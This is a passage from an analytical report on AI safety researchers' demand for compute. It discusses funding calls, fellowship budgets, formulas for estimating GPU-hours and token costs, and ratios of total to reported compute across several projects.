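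That is a small gain for ten times the hardware. But Chen and colleagues rank each paper against others on the same topic, so their estimate, like the surveys, leaves out any benefit of moving to a topic that needs more compute. They also have no data on how long the GPUs ran, and only 38.5% of the papers reported both the GPU model and the number of GPUs.

People are also usually the larger expense. Hao and colleagues surveyed authors and found a median of four contributors and 123 days per project. Renting the median paper's four GPUs continuously for that long would cost about $16,000, assuming A100s at $1.35 an hour each. Four full-time researchers would cost several times that, though many contributors are probably part-time. So it makes sense that researchers would spend a doubled budget on staff first. When compute does hold back a project of this size, providing more may be fairly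 cheap.

### Whether the 2022 answers hold for safety work in 2026

CSET ran its survey months before the release of ChatGPT. Its respondents worked in fields such as computer vision, robotics and language processing, and the paper reports no separate results for safety researchers. Micah Musser, the report's lead author, later wrote in The Hill that AI policy should serve the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That was reasonable advice for AI research in general, but many safety researchers study exactly those models, so they probably resemble the survey's heavy users more than its typical respondent. Gelles and colleagues say that heavy users and people who work on language models have unusual needs, and that the survey included too few of either group to draw strong conclusions.

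Current models also take more compute to study. A reasoning model writes a lot of intermediate text before it answers, and an agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task. An experiment that once needed one short reply per question can now need many thousands of tokens, and researchers have to repeat it to see how much the results vary.

AI agents may also be changing how much human time a project takes. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that write entire software features on their own. If agents cut the researcher time for a small project from four months to two, the hypothetical lab would have enough people for six small projects but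 enough compute for only four, so compute would limit the lab's work even though the lab had as much of it as before.

The MATS interviews also suggest why this might not happen. Experienced engineers got much more out of the agents than junior ones, who often accepted bad code. If senior engineers have to check everything the agents produce, they could run out of time before they run out of GPU-hours. Agents also use compute, so token costs offset some of the savings on salaries.

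In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 16 interviews covered possible limits on automating AI research. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 of them and data in five. But researchers who believe that compute will slow this automation could still need another colleague more than extra compute for their own next paper.

### What the safety field names as its bottleneck

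Most recent evidence from the safety field points to a shortage of experienced people. The organisations in the MATS interviews had plenty of promising junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them, even where money was available. Compute appears in the report's recommendations only as shared clusters where fellows could practise working with large codebases. This is weak evidence that compute is plentiful, because MATS was studying talent needs and based its report on impressions from interviews with people who hire and fund, not on a survey of people who run experiments.

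*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a February 2026 summit on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The organisers report broad agreement that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint on AI safety. This comes from their summary of memos that attendees wrote, and the published survey questions don't ask about it. One commenter objected that the organisers had selected attendees partly for their views, and guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' reading before the event may have had some influence, but less than the commenter suggested.

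The contrast between talent and funding also leaves it unclear whether researchers lack compute. A field with enough money can still be short of compute if there is none to buy, and on-demand H100s were sold out in the month of the survey. Some researchers can also have no budget for compute even when the field has enough money in total.

Other recent work identifies different shortages. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and ethics researchers rated the barriers to studies with human participants. Among material resources, they ranked lack of time as the most serious, followed by funding and then access to participants. Such studies need little compute, so the ranking can't be applied to interpretability or model organisms. *Expert Survey* (2025), on priorities in AI reliability and security research, suggests that a lack of specialised talent and limited access to advanced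 models may explain why some areas receive too little work. This is an interpretation, not a result of the survey. More compute wouldn't solve the access problem, since extra GPUs don't help a researcher study a closed model that the company won't let them examine.

Meanwhile, the number of people who need compute is growing quickly. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from the field's research fellowships in 2026, and many programmes accept fewer people than they have room for. If many of these fellows go on to run experiments, demand for compute will rise even if senior supervisors remain scarcer. In its question about a doubled budget, CSET asked people to choose between another colleague and more compute. Neither MATS nor the summit's organisers report asking anyone to make that choice, though a separate questionnaire has asked safety researchers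 about extra compute.

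## Unmet demand for compute among safety researchers

*Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* appears to date from the early 2020s and was posted on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems act as people intend. It linked to a form, which took less than ten minutes, asking how much extra compute might speed up the respondent's research. The author was considering a compute cluster for academic alignment groups and independent researchers that would belong to no university, and wanted to know how many people would use it. The author does not appear to have published any results.

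One argument for the cluster was that it would save researchers time. Groups outside industry spent many hours managing small numbers of servers, applying for compute grants and dealing with university rules on hiring and procurement. A central organisation could pay engineers better and buy hardware more cheaply. Independent researchers stood to gain most, since some had no GPUs with large memory. But the author was unsure about demand, because some groups could already use large university clusters.

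The replies gave more reason for doubt. One commenter said Google was already lending out its own AI chips for free, but many went unused because people couldn't afford the few hundred dollars a month for the cloud services around them, and so thought it better to pay researchers' cloud bills. The author agreed that this should probably come first. Another commenter offered compute from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, with as little bureaucracy as possible. So at least two suppliers were offering nearly free compute while the author was trying to find out how short of it researchers were. Part of the shortage may have been that researchers lacked small sums of money or didn't know who was offering what.

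Even a full set of answers would have been hard to turn into a numerical estimate of demand, because the post doesn't include a price for the extra compute.

### How the shortfall changes with the price

Suppose 20 safety researchers each use 2,000 H100-hours a year, which is all they can get for free. If free hours were unlimited, each would use 6,000. If they had to pay $2 from their own grants for every hour above the first 2,000, each would use 3,000.

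The group is short of 20 × 4,000 = 80,000 hours by the first definition and 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 hours by the second. A funder who pays $2 an hour would need $160,000 to cover the first shortfall and $40,000 to cover the second.

Other prices give other answers. If each researcher's demand falls in a straight line between those two points, it drops by 1,500 hours for every extra dollar:

| Price of an extra H100-hour | Hours each researcher would use | Unmet demand of all 20 |
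|---|---|---|
| Free | 6,000 | 80,000 |
| $1.00 | 4,500 | 50,000 |
| $2.00 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| $2.67 | 2,000 | 0 |

At the October 2026 market price of $2.74 per hour, none of the 20 people would buy any extra hours. Their unmet demand is either 80,000 hours or zero, depending on the price used to measure it.

The price also affects what a funder gets for the money. If the funder gives away all 80,000 hours, 60,000 of them go to experiments that researchers value at less than $2 an hour, since they would buy only 20,000 hours at that price. If demand falls linearly with price, those 60,000 hours are worth about $1 each on average. The funder then pays $120,000 for experiments that the researchers value at about $60,000, so the researchers would prefer to receive the cash.

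What a researcher would pay is often a poor measure of what her experiment is worth, though this argument relies on it. A PhD student with no research budget buys nothing at any price, however good her idea, and 85% of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no cloud budget. Researchers who pay by the hour are also likely to cut repeat runs first, which benefit everyone who later relies on the result. So the paid figure can understate the useful shortfall, especially for students and independent researchers, while the free figure overstates it.

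A funder could narrow the range by offering applicants a choice, such as 5,000 H100-hours or $5,000 in cash. Applicants who took the hours would show that they valued them at $1 or more each. Grant calls don't offer that choice, but they require applicants to write a proposal and name a sum, which tests demand better than ticking a box on a form.

### Open Philanthropy's $40 million call

Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, issued the largest call for proposals and expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) described the call as "partly an experiment to inform us about the demand for funding" in the field.

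Applying was easy. Researchers began with a 300-word expression of interest, could submit as many as they liked, and could apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. Someone who expected to go into industry, for example, could still ask for money to start a university lab. These rules help a funder find good projects it would otherwise miss, but they also raise the number of applications above the number of people who would take the money.

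Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how many applications the call received or how much it granted through the call in total. The nearest figure is in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which reports that its giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The chief executive credits the call with contributing to the increase. The total includes grants unrelated to the call, so the call's own share could be much smaller. Still, the $111 million increase is nearly three times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on the call, and it had said it would spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

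The increase could mean that many good projects had been waiting for money. But before the call opened, Open Philanthropy had looked for opportunities it was missing, and Peter Favaloro, who makes its technical safety grants, wrote that the team was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" ones it found. Either the good projects were hard to find, or researchers developed some of them because a funder asked.

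Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the same team, gives reasons to believe the second explanation in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025). He spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for them, pitching research ideas to promising people and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. The researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for compute to run an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague $1 million to try to found something ambitious in software verification, which became a startup. A count of demand would have included a $10,000 request for compute before those conversations and a $1 million request for an organisation after them.

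The number of grantmakers also limited how much the funder could give. Mendel reports that his team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and that the team thinks the added grants did about as much good per dollar as the earlier ones. If applicants had been running out of good ideas, the later grants should have been worse. The $157 million may therefore reflect how many proposals a small staff could assess, and demand could be considerably larger. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Mendel was recruiting at the time and his team was judging its own grants.

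Applicants to the call could request either research expenses only, which covered hosted models, cloud computing and paid human data but not salaries, or funding for a whole project, with salaries and expenses in one budget. Extra compute competed with little else the applicant wanted in an expenses-only request, but in a whole-project budget it competed with salaries, such as an assistant's pay. Nobody seems to have published the average compute request in each category. Comparing the two would show how much of safety researchers' demand for compute remains when the same budget must also cover salaries.

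These figures are already out of date because the same funder has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. It now encourages its strongest grantees to think about how they could spend more, including on compute. That may well be good for research, but it makes their budgets weaker evidence of what they lacked, since the funder has helped set them.

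### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a funding call named the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of the applications.

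New partners added £12 million to the Alignment Project's original £15 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the programme's official page, more than £27 million went to over 60 projects in the first round, or about £450,000 each. At that average, the original £15 million would have funded about 33 projects.

Roughly 740 applications went unfunded, but the unmet demand they represent depends on how high the quality bar is set. At the average award, all of them would add up to about £333 million, twelve times what the project gave out. Many were presumably weak or outside the project's subject. The institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team strength, and invited only the 101 best to write full proposals. If only the 41 that it shortlisted and then rejected count,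 the total falls to about £18 million.

The institute has not separated compute from other costs in the requests. If compute made up a tenth of every budget, the unfunded applications would include about £33 million in compute requests. If it made up a third, they would include about £110 million. For the shortlisted unfunded applications alone, the totals would be under £2 million and about £6 million.

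The funded projects also differ too much for one share to fit them all, as three examples the institute describes show. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues will apply the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems, which probably takes almost no compute. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a new method for training models "at meaningful scale", which takes a lot of compute. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a whole AI system designed to be safe, and could probably use far more compute than a grant of this size would buy. If all three had been turned down, counting them as unmet demand for compute would have been wrong for the economics project and far too low for LawZero.

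The project can also offer cloud and API credits on top of the grant. A researcher who expects credits has less reason to put compute in her budget, so even a full breakdown of the requested money might leave out much of the compute she planned to use. More generally, only some applicants to these calls want the money for compute.

When the institute announced the 60 projects, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. The programme's page now says that a similar scheme is unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants should follow. Some of the 740 will have given up and some will have found money elsewhere, so the number who still want funding is unknown.

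### One project, several applications

Researchers usually apply to more than one funder. Open Philanthropy's call listed six other programmes, three of them run by the UK AI Security Institute. By 2026 researchers had more options. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a public digest based partly on best guesses, lists 11 funders, from Coefficient Giving down to programmes that give a few million dollars a year.

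Adding up applications from different calls exaggerates the shortfall because some projects apply to more than one call. If one call receives 800 applications and another 500, and 300 projects apply to both, there are 1,300 applications but only 1,000 projects. If each call funds 60 projects and no project is funded twice, the funders reject 1,180 applications, but only 880 projects go unfunded. Counting rejections therefore overstates the number of unfunded projects by about a third.

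Funding figures also overlap, because funders in this field often give to each other. The bulletin warns that some sums appear in more than one of its rows. For example, FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, runs a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. Comparing the total of all applications with the total of all announced budgets would therefore count some requests and some money twice.

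A request for more money doesn't always mean that a group is short of it. In a discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post recruiting for Coefficient Giving, a commenter named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He asked why they still had room for more if the funder had so much to give. The reply was that such groups may want money from other sources to avoid depending on one funder, or their extra projects may be worthwhile but not as good as the alternatives. Some had recently received a grant and then found more uses for money, and others were waiting for a grantmaker with time to look at them.

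Only the last two of these cases are unmet demand in the ordinary sense, and in both, grantmakers' attention is the scarce input. The exchange also suggests that some good organisations go without money a funder would be willing to give them, but that a careful funder would not want to fill the whole gap between what organisations have and what they could spend.

Independent researchers are in a different position from those five organisations. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, which favours people its staff already know. Smaller funders take more chances on individuals but have much less to give. Manifund, a platform where donors and appointed grantmakers fund public proposals, made 234 grants in 2025 worth about $6 million in total, across all kinds of safety work. The average grant, about $25,600, would rent one H100 for a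 little over a year, with nothing left for the researcher's living costs.

### Closed and oversubscribed programmes

The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* states that CAIS is not currently accepting requests to use its donated GPUs. It says capacity is limited and that the form is mainly for professors, although others may apply. While applications are closed, the form doesn't record new demand. The notice doesn't give enough detail to confirm the obvious explanation, that researchers wanted more hours than the cluster had. CAIS might also have closed the form because it had no one to review applications or was changing the hardware.

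Nobody can count the people who would have applied for compute but didn't. For example, a student who read that the application form was for professors may not have applied while it was open. Demand from the researchers with the least access is therefore probably the hardest to measure.

Two other programmes restricted applications because they lacked staff, which is not evidence that demand from researchers fell. In *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI says it considers only researchers nominated by experts because it can't evaluate more, though it planned to open public calls. Coefficient Giving closed one of its requests for proposals so that staff could spend more time looking for founders of new organisations, and says in its recruiting post that it would have preferred to have enough staff to do both.

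In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving's staff write that they and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, such as policy work in neglected countries and security software for AI developers. A field can thus have hundreds of unfunded applications while its funders still lack the ones they want. This shortage of founders matters less for compute than it seems to, because most of the missing projects need few GPUs.

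The best-known figure for public computing programmes in the United States is the number of people they served, which doesn't measure unmet demand. Allen and Taufer report that the NAIRR pilot served about 900 research teams and educators, but they don't give the hours requested or the hours available, which are needed to calculate how oversubscribed it was. Safety researchers would also be a small part of any such ratio, because the pilot served every kind of AI research and teaching.

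Success rates for ordinary research grants can fall because funders make fewer grants, as well as because demand rises. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation, which runs the pilot, funded 26% of proposals in one year and 19% in the next, fiscal year 2025. The foundation also made about 20% fewer new grants on a steady budget. If the success rates and the fall in new grants cover the same grants, the number of proposals rose by only about 9%. The success rate would then have fallen to about 24% if the foundation had made as many grants as before, so most of the drop came from the cut in grants. Similarly, a safety programme that suddenly rejects more people may have received more proposals, or it may have decided to make fewer and larger grants.

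### The UK study of demand to 2035

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hired Technopolis and London Economics to estimate how much AI compute the whole country will want up to 2035. They are measuring demand with a survey instead of inferring it from grant applications. The survey, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, takes 15 to 20 minutes and has four parts, covering who the respondents are, how much advanced compute they use now (in GPUs), how they expect this to grow, and how they get access and what stands in the way.

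The design improves in some ways on the surveys of academics. The consultants ask for one answer from each organisation or research group, so 200 people don't all report the same shared cluster. They also ask about present use and future growth separately, which shows how much more compute each respondent expects to use than she uses today. But one person, probably a senior one, answers for everybody, and that answer may not reflect the experience of a student who waits three days for a GPU.

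The study is of limited use for estimating safety researchers' demand for compute. It covers every kind of user who might want AI compute, and the consultants promise to publish only aggregated results, so even the finished estimate is unlikely to include a separate figure for safety groups. Britain also has few safety groups, so a handful with large growth plans could change any such figure substantially.

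The consultants' introduction to the survey doesn't mention prices either. A group head asked how many GPUs she will need several years from now has to guess what they will cost and who will pay for them.

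## Estimating the compute of one project

A researcher planning a single project can calculate most of the compute it will use. This per-project estimate, given in GPU-hours or money, is usually the main evidence a funder has when deciding on a compute request. The calculation is simple multiplication, and most of the uncertainty comes from the term for experiments that never appear in the paper.

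### Two formulas

For experiments on chips that the researcher rents or shares, the estimate is:

GPU-hours = runs × GPUs per run × hours per run × total-to-reported ratio

A run is one complete execution of an experiment, such as training a model once. The number of runs is usually the number of conditions (the versions of the experiment being compared) times the number of seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, and repeating each condition with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. The number of GPUs depends mainly on how much memory the model needs. The hours each run takes depend on the model, the data and the chip.

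The total-to-reported ratio is all the compute a project used, including failed and exploratory runs, divided by the compute used for the published results. A ratio of 5 means that for every GPU-hour used for the published results, the project used four more on other runs.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare five ways of fine-tuning a model, with four seeds each, for a total of 20 runs. If each run takes four H100s for six hours, or 24 GPU-hours, the experiment takes 480 GPU-hours and costs $1,200 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. That is enough only if she already knows exactly what to run and nothing goes wrong. If the whole project uses 5 times as much compute as this experiment, the total comes to 2,400 GPU-hours and $6,000. If it uses 10 times as much, the total comes to 4,800 GPU-hours and $12,000.

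For experiments on hosted models, the estimate is:

dollars = tasks × attempts per task × models × tokens per attempt × price per token × total-to-reported ratio

Tasks are the questions in the test, and researchers usually attempt each one several times. A careful estimate adds the cost of the tokens sent to the cost of the tokens generated. With 500 questions, ten attempts at each, four models and 2,000 tokens per attempt, a test uses 40 million tokens. At an average price of $5 per million, it costs $200, or $1,000 with a ratio of 5.

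Token counts are easy to underestimate for reasoning models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the compute used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. During one stage of training, the reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the test above would cost $1,000 before applying the ratio and $5,000 after.

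### Why the ratio matters most

Doubling any term in either formula doubles the total, but the ratio matters most because it varies most and is the hardest to know in advance. The researcher chooses the number of runs, the model's size largely determines the number of GPUs, and providers publish their prices. The 480 GPU-hours in the example would cost about $1,100 at the March 2026 contract price for H100s and about $1,700 at October's advertised hourly rate. Ratios measured in recent projects range from about 2 to 40, so the same project would cost between $2,400 and $48,000.

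Estimates of the hours per run can also be badly wrong. Khandelwal and colleagues found that calculating training time from a chip's advertised speed gave an answer about six times too low. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, adds another source of error. Morrison and colleagues found that the GPUs updating Olmo 3's reasoning models sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for other GPUs to generate attempts. A researcher who budgeted only for the time those GPUs spent computing would underestimate the hours needed on them by a factor of four. She can avoid both mistakes by timing a short trial on the chips she plans to use, though she still won't know how many of her ideas will fail.

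### Ratios measured on single projects

The best-known early measurement is by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They went through the logs of every training job behind an earlier project of Strubell's, a language-analysis model that had won a best-paper award at a leading NLP conference. The project ran 4,789 jobs over 172 days, lasting from three minutes (for a job that crashed) to nine days. Together the jobs took 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running continuously for six months. Renting that much compute would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000 at the time.

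Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours and would have cost at most $175. Budgeting for a single run would therefore have underestimated the project's compute by a factor of about 2,000. But a single run is an unfairly small baseline. Strubell and colleagues estimated that adapting the model to a new dataset would take 24 runs with different settings, or 2,880 GPU-hours, and the project used about 83 times that. Neither number is quite the ratio of total to reported compute, because they did not estimate how much compute produced the results in the original paper.

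More recent projects have much lower ratios of total compute to final-run compute. Olmo 3 used 8.34 million H100 GPU-hours, including 1.49 million for the final training runs, a ratio of 5.6. The rest went to failed runs, ablations (runs that leave out one part of a method to see what it contributes), and tests of different settings and data mixtures. Morrison and colleagues' total excludes another 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip, which the team used to generate training data.

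The ratio varied widely between stages. It was about 3 for pre-training, which uses the most compute, and above 11 for every later stage of fine-tuning the models to follow instructions or to reason. For the stage that trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, it was about 34, because the final runs were small and the team tried many approaches. The later stages are probably the better guide to external safety research, which seldom involves pre-training.

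In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) used even more detailed records to study Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. The French research lab Kyutai, which developed Moshi over nine months, gave them the logs of 3,534 training runs and totals for the text model on which Moshi is built. Developing the text model, which followed fairly standard methods, took about 6.5 times the compute of its final training run, compared with about 40 times for Moshi's main model, which was a new kind of system. López-Rauhut and colleagues conclude that the ratio depends heavily on how new the approach is.

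They also reported that design and tuning took 71% of the compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, ablations and safety analyses 11%, and final training less than 4%. Avoiding every crashed run and unusable model would therefore have saved only about a seventh of the compute. Most of the rest went on finding out what worked, which is hard to avoid in research.

Kyutai published the ablations and safety analyses, so the compute used for them arguably counts toward the reported results. Together with final training, they account for about 15% of the total, so the ratio of total compute to compute behind the reported results is about 7. If only final training counts, the ratio is more than 25. Two researchers could therefore honestly give a funder ratios that differ by a factor of almost four for the same project.

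The project also used nearly 89% of its compute on 13% of its runs. Multiplying the number of runs by the compute of a typical run would have missed most of the total. For a project with both small trials and large final runs, it is safer to apply the formula to each size of run separately and add the results.

### What companies spend

Denain and Wu's study for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), compared whole companies. Final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Total research compute spending was therefore about 10, 8 and 4 times the spending on final runs, respectively.

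The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how much computation it took to train each company's released models, then converted that to dollars by assuming a chip efficiency and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

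Here are the company figures next to those for single projects:

| Project or company | What counts as the final compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell's NLP project | One training run | about 2,000 |
| Strubell's NLP project | One round of tuning | about 83 |
| Olmo 3, all stages | Final training runs | 5.6 |
| Olmo 3, pre-training | Final pre-training runs | about 3 |
| Olmo 3, later fine-tuning stages | Final run of each stage | over 11 |
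| Moshi, text model | Final training | about 6.5 |
| Moshi, main model | Final training | about 40 |
| OpenAI | Final runs of released models | about 10 |
| Z.ai | Final runs of released models | about 8 |
| MiniMax | Final runs of released models | about 4 |

The company ratios are rough. MiniMax's ratio depends heavily on one video model, whose final training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model and related models, the share of spending on final runs falls to 12.2% and the ratio rises to about 8. Denain and Wu note that this adjustment probably overcorrects, since they could not also remove the research spending on those models.

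Company ratios are probably too high for an external safety project. A company's research budget covers models it never releases and basic research that may not lead to a product for years. Few academics would count such work toward a single project. A company's final compute also includes only one successful training run per model, while a typical paper's published results include comparisons, repeat runs and ablations. Companies also have enough compute to explore for much longer than a student with four GPUs, so a low ratio in her project may only mean that she ran out of compute.

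Other differences suggest higher ratios for safety research. Companies prepare carefully for a final run that costs millions of dollars, while researchers can cheaply repeat a $60 run whenever something looks odd. Strubell's project had thousands of fairly cheap jobs and by far the highest ratios in the table. Safety researchers also often look for behaviour that nobody has produced before, which is closer to building Moshi's main model than to training a standard text model.

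Without data from safety projects, a ratio between 5 and 10 is a reasonable guess for a project that applies a known method. The ratio could be several times higher for a project that has to invent its method.

### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

Even a correct ratio can mislead if the plan changes, because exploratory work doesn't necessarily grow with the final experiment. In the fine-tuning example, a ratio of 5 means 480 GPU-hours of reported runs and 1,920 of everything else. If a reviewer later asks for eight seeds per condition instead of four, the reported runs double to 960 GPU-hours, but the other 1,920 stay the same because the exploration is already over. The total rises to 2,880 GPU-hours and the ratio falls to 3. A funder who multiplied the larger experiment by 5 would have set aside 4,800 GPU-hours.

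The error goes the other way for a project with a small final experiment. Someone who plans a single 24-GPU-hour run as a demonstration may still need weeks of trials to make it work, and a budget of 120 GPU-hours would run out early. For such a project, it is better to estimate exploration directly, for example as weeks of work multiplied by GPU-hours per week, and then add the final runs.

Queries to hosted models may need a smaller multiplier than training. A researcher can test a prompt on 20 questions before paying for 500, and if she saves the answers, she can fix a scoring mistake without querying the models again. A mistake in the prompt is more expensive because she has to buy every answer again. None of the projects in the table measured a ratio for queries to hosted models.

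### What the NeurIPS question can tell a funder

One way to get better ratios is to ask researchers for them, as NeurIPS does in a checklist that every submitted paper must include. Question 8 asks whether the paper gives enough information on chips, memory and running time for others to reproduce each experiment, and the guidelines also call for the project's total compute.

If every author followed these guidelines, funders would have thousands of examples. They could see, for instance, how many GPU-hours a typical fine-tuning paper took and work out the ratio between that figure and the project total. But the question authors formally answer only covers reproducing the experiments, so they can answer yes without giving a total. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) answered yes and pointed to its GPU specifications and a table of running times, but its answer didn't mention the compute used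 by the whole project.

Authors can also answer no with little risk, since NeurIPS tells them that this is generally not grounds for rejection. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) answered no because the local cluster had not logged its use, but estimated that the experiments would take less than 24 hours on a modern GPU. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) also answered no, explaining that every experiment was small and ran on a single processor in minutes to hours. Both answers give a funder an upper limit on the cost of repeating the work, which is under $70 in the first case if the GPU is an H100, but neither gives the cost of the research itself.

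Three papers are too few to show how authors answer in general, but a larger check of NLP papers found a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues examined 240 papers that reported their GPUs, and only 92 (38%) gave any indication of how much compute the work used. Those indications varied too much for the team to build a comparable measure.

Even complete answers would miss projects that never led to a paper. If a funder pays for ten projects of 2,400 GPU-hours each and three produce no paper, the other seven would correctly report 2,400 GPU-hours each, but the funder would have paid for about 3,400 per published paper. The guidelines also cover processors, clusters and cloud providers but not tokens, so a researcher who spent $20,000 querying closed models could follow them fully without reporting that spending.

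The computer vision conference CVPR asks about compute more directly. Its 2026 submission form has one section for the compute needed to reproduce a paper's main result and another for the total, including all experiments and failed attempts. Dividing the second figure by the first would approximate the total-to-reported ratio. The organisers do not show reviewers the answers, so authors have less reason to understate how much compute they used.

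But both sections are optional, and only the hardware description is mandatory. In the copy of the form attached to Lundqvist (2026), a workshop paper, authors also report GPU hours and CPU hours as one figure. A CPU hour costs far less than an H100 hour, so a funder couldn't convert that total into dollars without knowing the mix. CVPR doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

Authors who didn't track their compute can still estimate the total afterwards, and CVPR suggests using cloud bills, cluster logs and experiment-tracking software. Applicants for compute grants could use the same records from their last project to calculate their own ratio. For a group that keeps doing the same kind of work, this ratio would probably be a better guide than any figure in the table.

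### A fellowship project that cost more than expected

Few researchers have publicly described how their expectations about compute were wrong. The clearest account comes from a fellow in the ninth MATS cohort, which ran for 12 weeks from January to March 2026. Beforehand, the fellow assumed that an ordinary salary would cover the cost of the experiments. Afterwards, the fellow thought that this was largely impossible and that serious work needed outside funding.

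MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week, so two fellows would have had $24,000 over the 12 weeks. The fellow and a teammate asked for about $3,000 more, which means the programme's estimate was only about 12% too low for this pair. The fellow's own estimate must have been much further off, but the account doesn't include it, so the factor is unknown.

The programme's estimate was much less accurate for a few other fellows, who worked on reinforcement learning and spent more than $40,000 in three months. If that was the cost per person, it was over three times the standard $12,000. Reinforcement learning is expensive partly because the model has to generate many attempts to learn from, which also drove up the cost of Olmo 3's reasoning models.

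Exploration explains some of the fellow's surprise. The team spent about five of its 12 weeks on small experiments to find a project, while most other teams, as far as the fellow knew, spent two weeks at most. An estimate that covers only the final experiments leaves out this exploration. The fellow also began running experiments on 32 GPUs for half an hour instead of two GPUs for eight hours. Both use 16 GPU-hours and cost about the same, but a researcher who gets results in half an hour can run many more experiments in a week, which raises the weekly bill.

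The fellows also got their compute for free, and this one admitted that the team could have been much more careful with it. A researcher paying from her own salary would have run fewer experiments, so the account probably overstates what a self-funded version of the project would have cost. It can't be used to calculate the ratio of total to reported compute either, because the fellow didn't separate the cost of the final results from the rest. The fellow wished that papers would declare the compute used for all their initial experiments, which is close to what NeurIPS already asks for.

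MATS first advertised its next cohort, in summer 2026, with the same budget of $12,000 for 12 weeks. According to the fellow, it then doubled the budget to $2,000 a week to encourage more ambitious projects, so the increase doesn't prove that MATS thought its old estimate was wrong. A larger budget also changes which projects fellows attempt, so their spending under it is weak evidence of what the earlier projects needed.

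The budget has since risen again. The autumn cohort received $8,000 a month, or about $1,850 a week. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers up to $8,000 a month on its non-technical tracks and up to $16,000 on its technical ones. Over 12 weeks, the technical maximum is about $44,000, close to what the reinforcement learning fellows had spent a year earlier. H100 rental prices rose 35% during 2026, so a doubled budget paid for only about one and a half times as many H100-hours.

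## Estimates for interpretability and model organism projects

Published papers now give enough figures to estimate the GPU-hours of a typical interpretability or model organism project. Many projects cost less than $1,000 in compute. The largest, which build interpretability tools for a whole family of models, can use as much compute as four H100s provide in a year, plus storage that few universities could afford.

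### What each step consumes

An interpretability project starts by running text through a model and recording its activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) assumes that an H100 GPU runs at half its advertised speed, or about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour. At the October 2026 market price of $2.74 an hour, a dollar buys about 6.6 × 10^17 operations.

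The projects that use the least compute train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. Running 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, takes less than two minutes on an H100. If the researcher keeps one set of activations per text, the data take up less than 100 megabytes, and a laptop can train the probe.

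Sparse autoencoders need far more data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to split a model's activations into features, patterns that often match a concept a person can recognise. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to imitate a calculation inside the model, predicting the output of one part of a layer from its input. Both learn from the activations of millions or billions of tokens, which can fill a lot of disk space:

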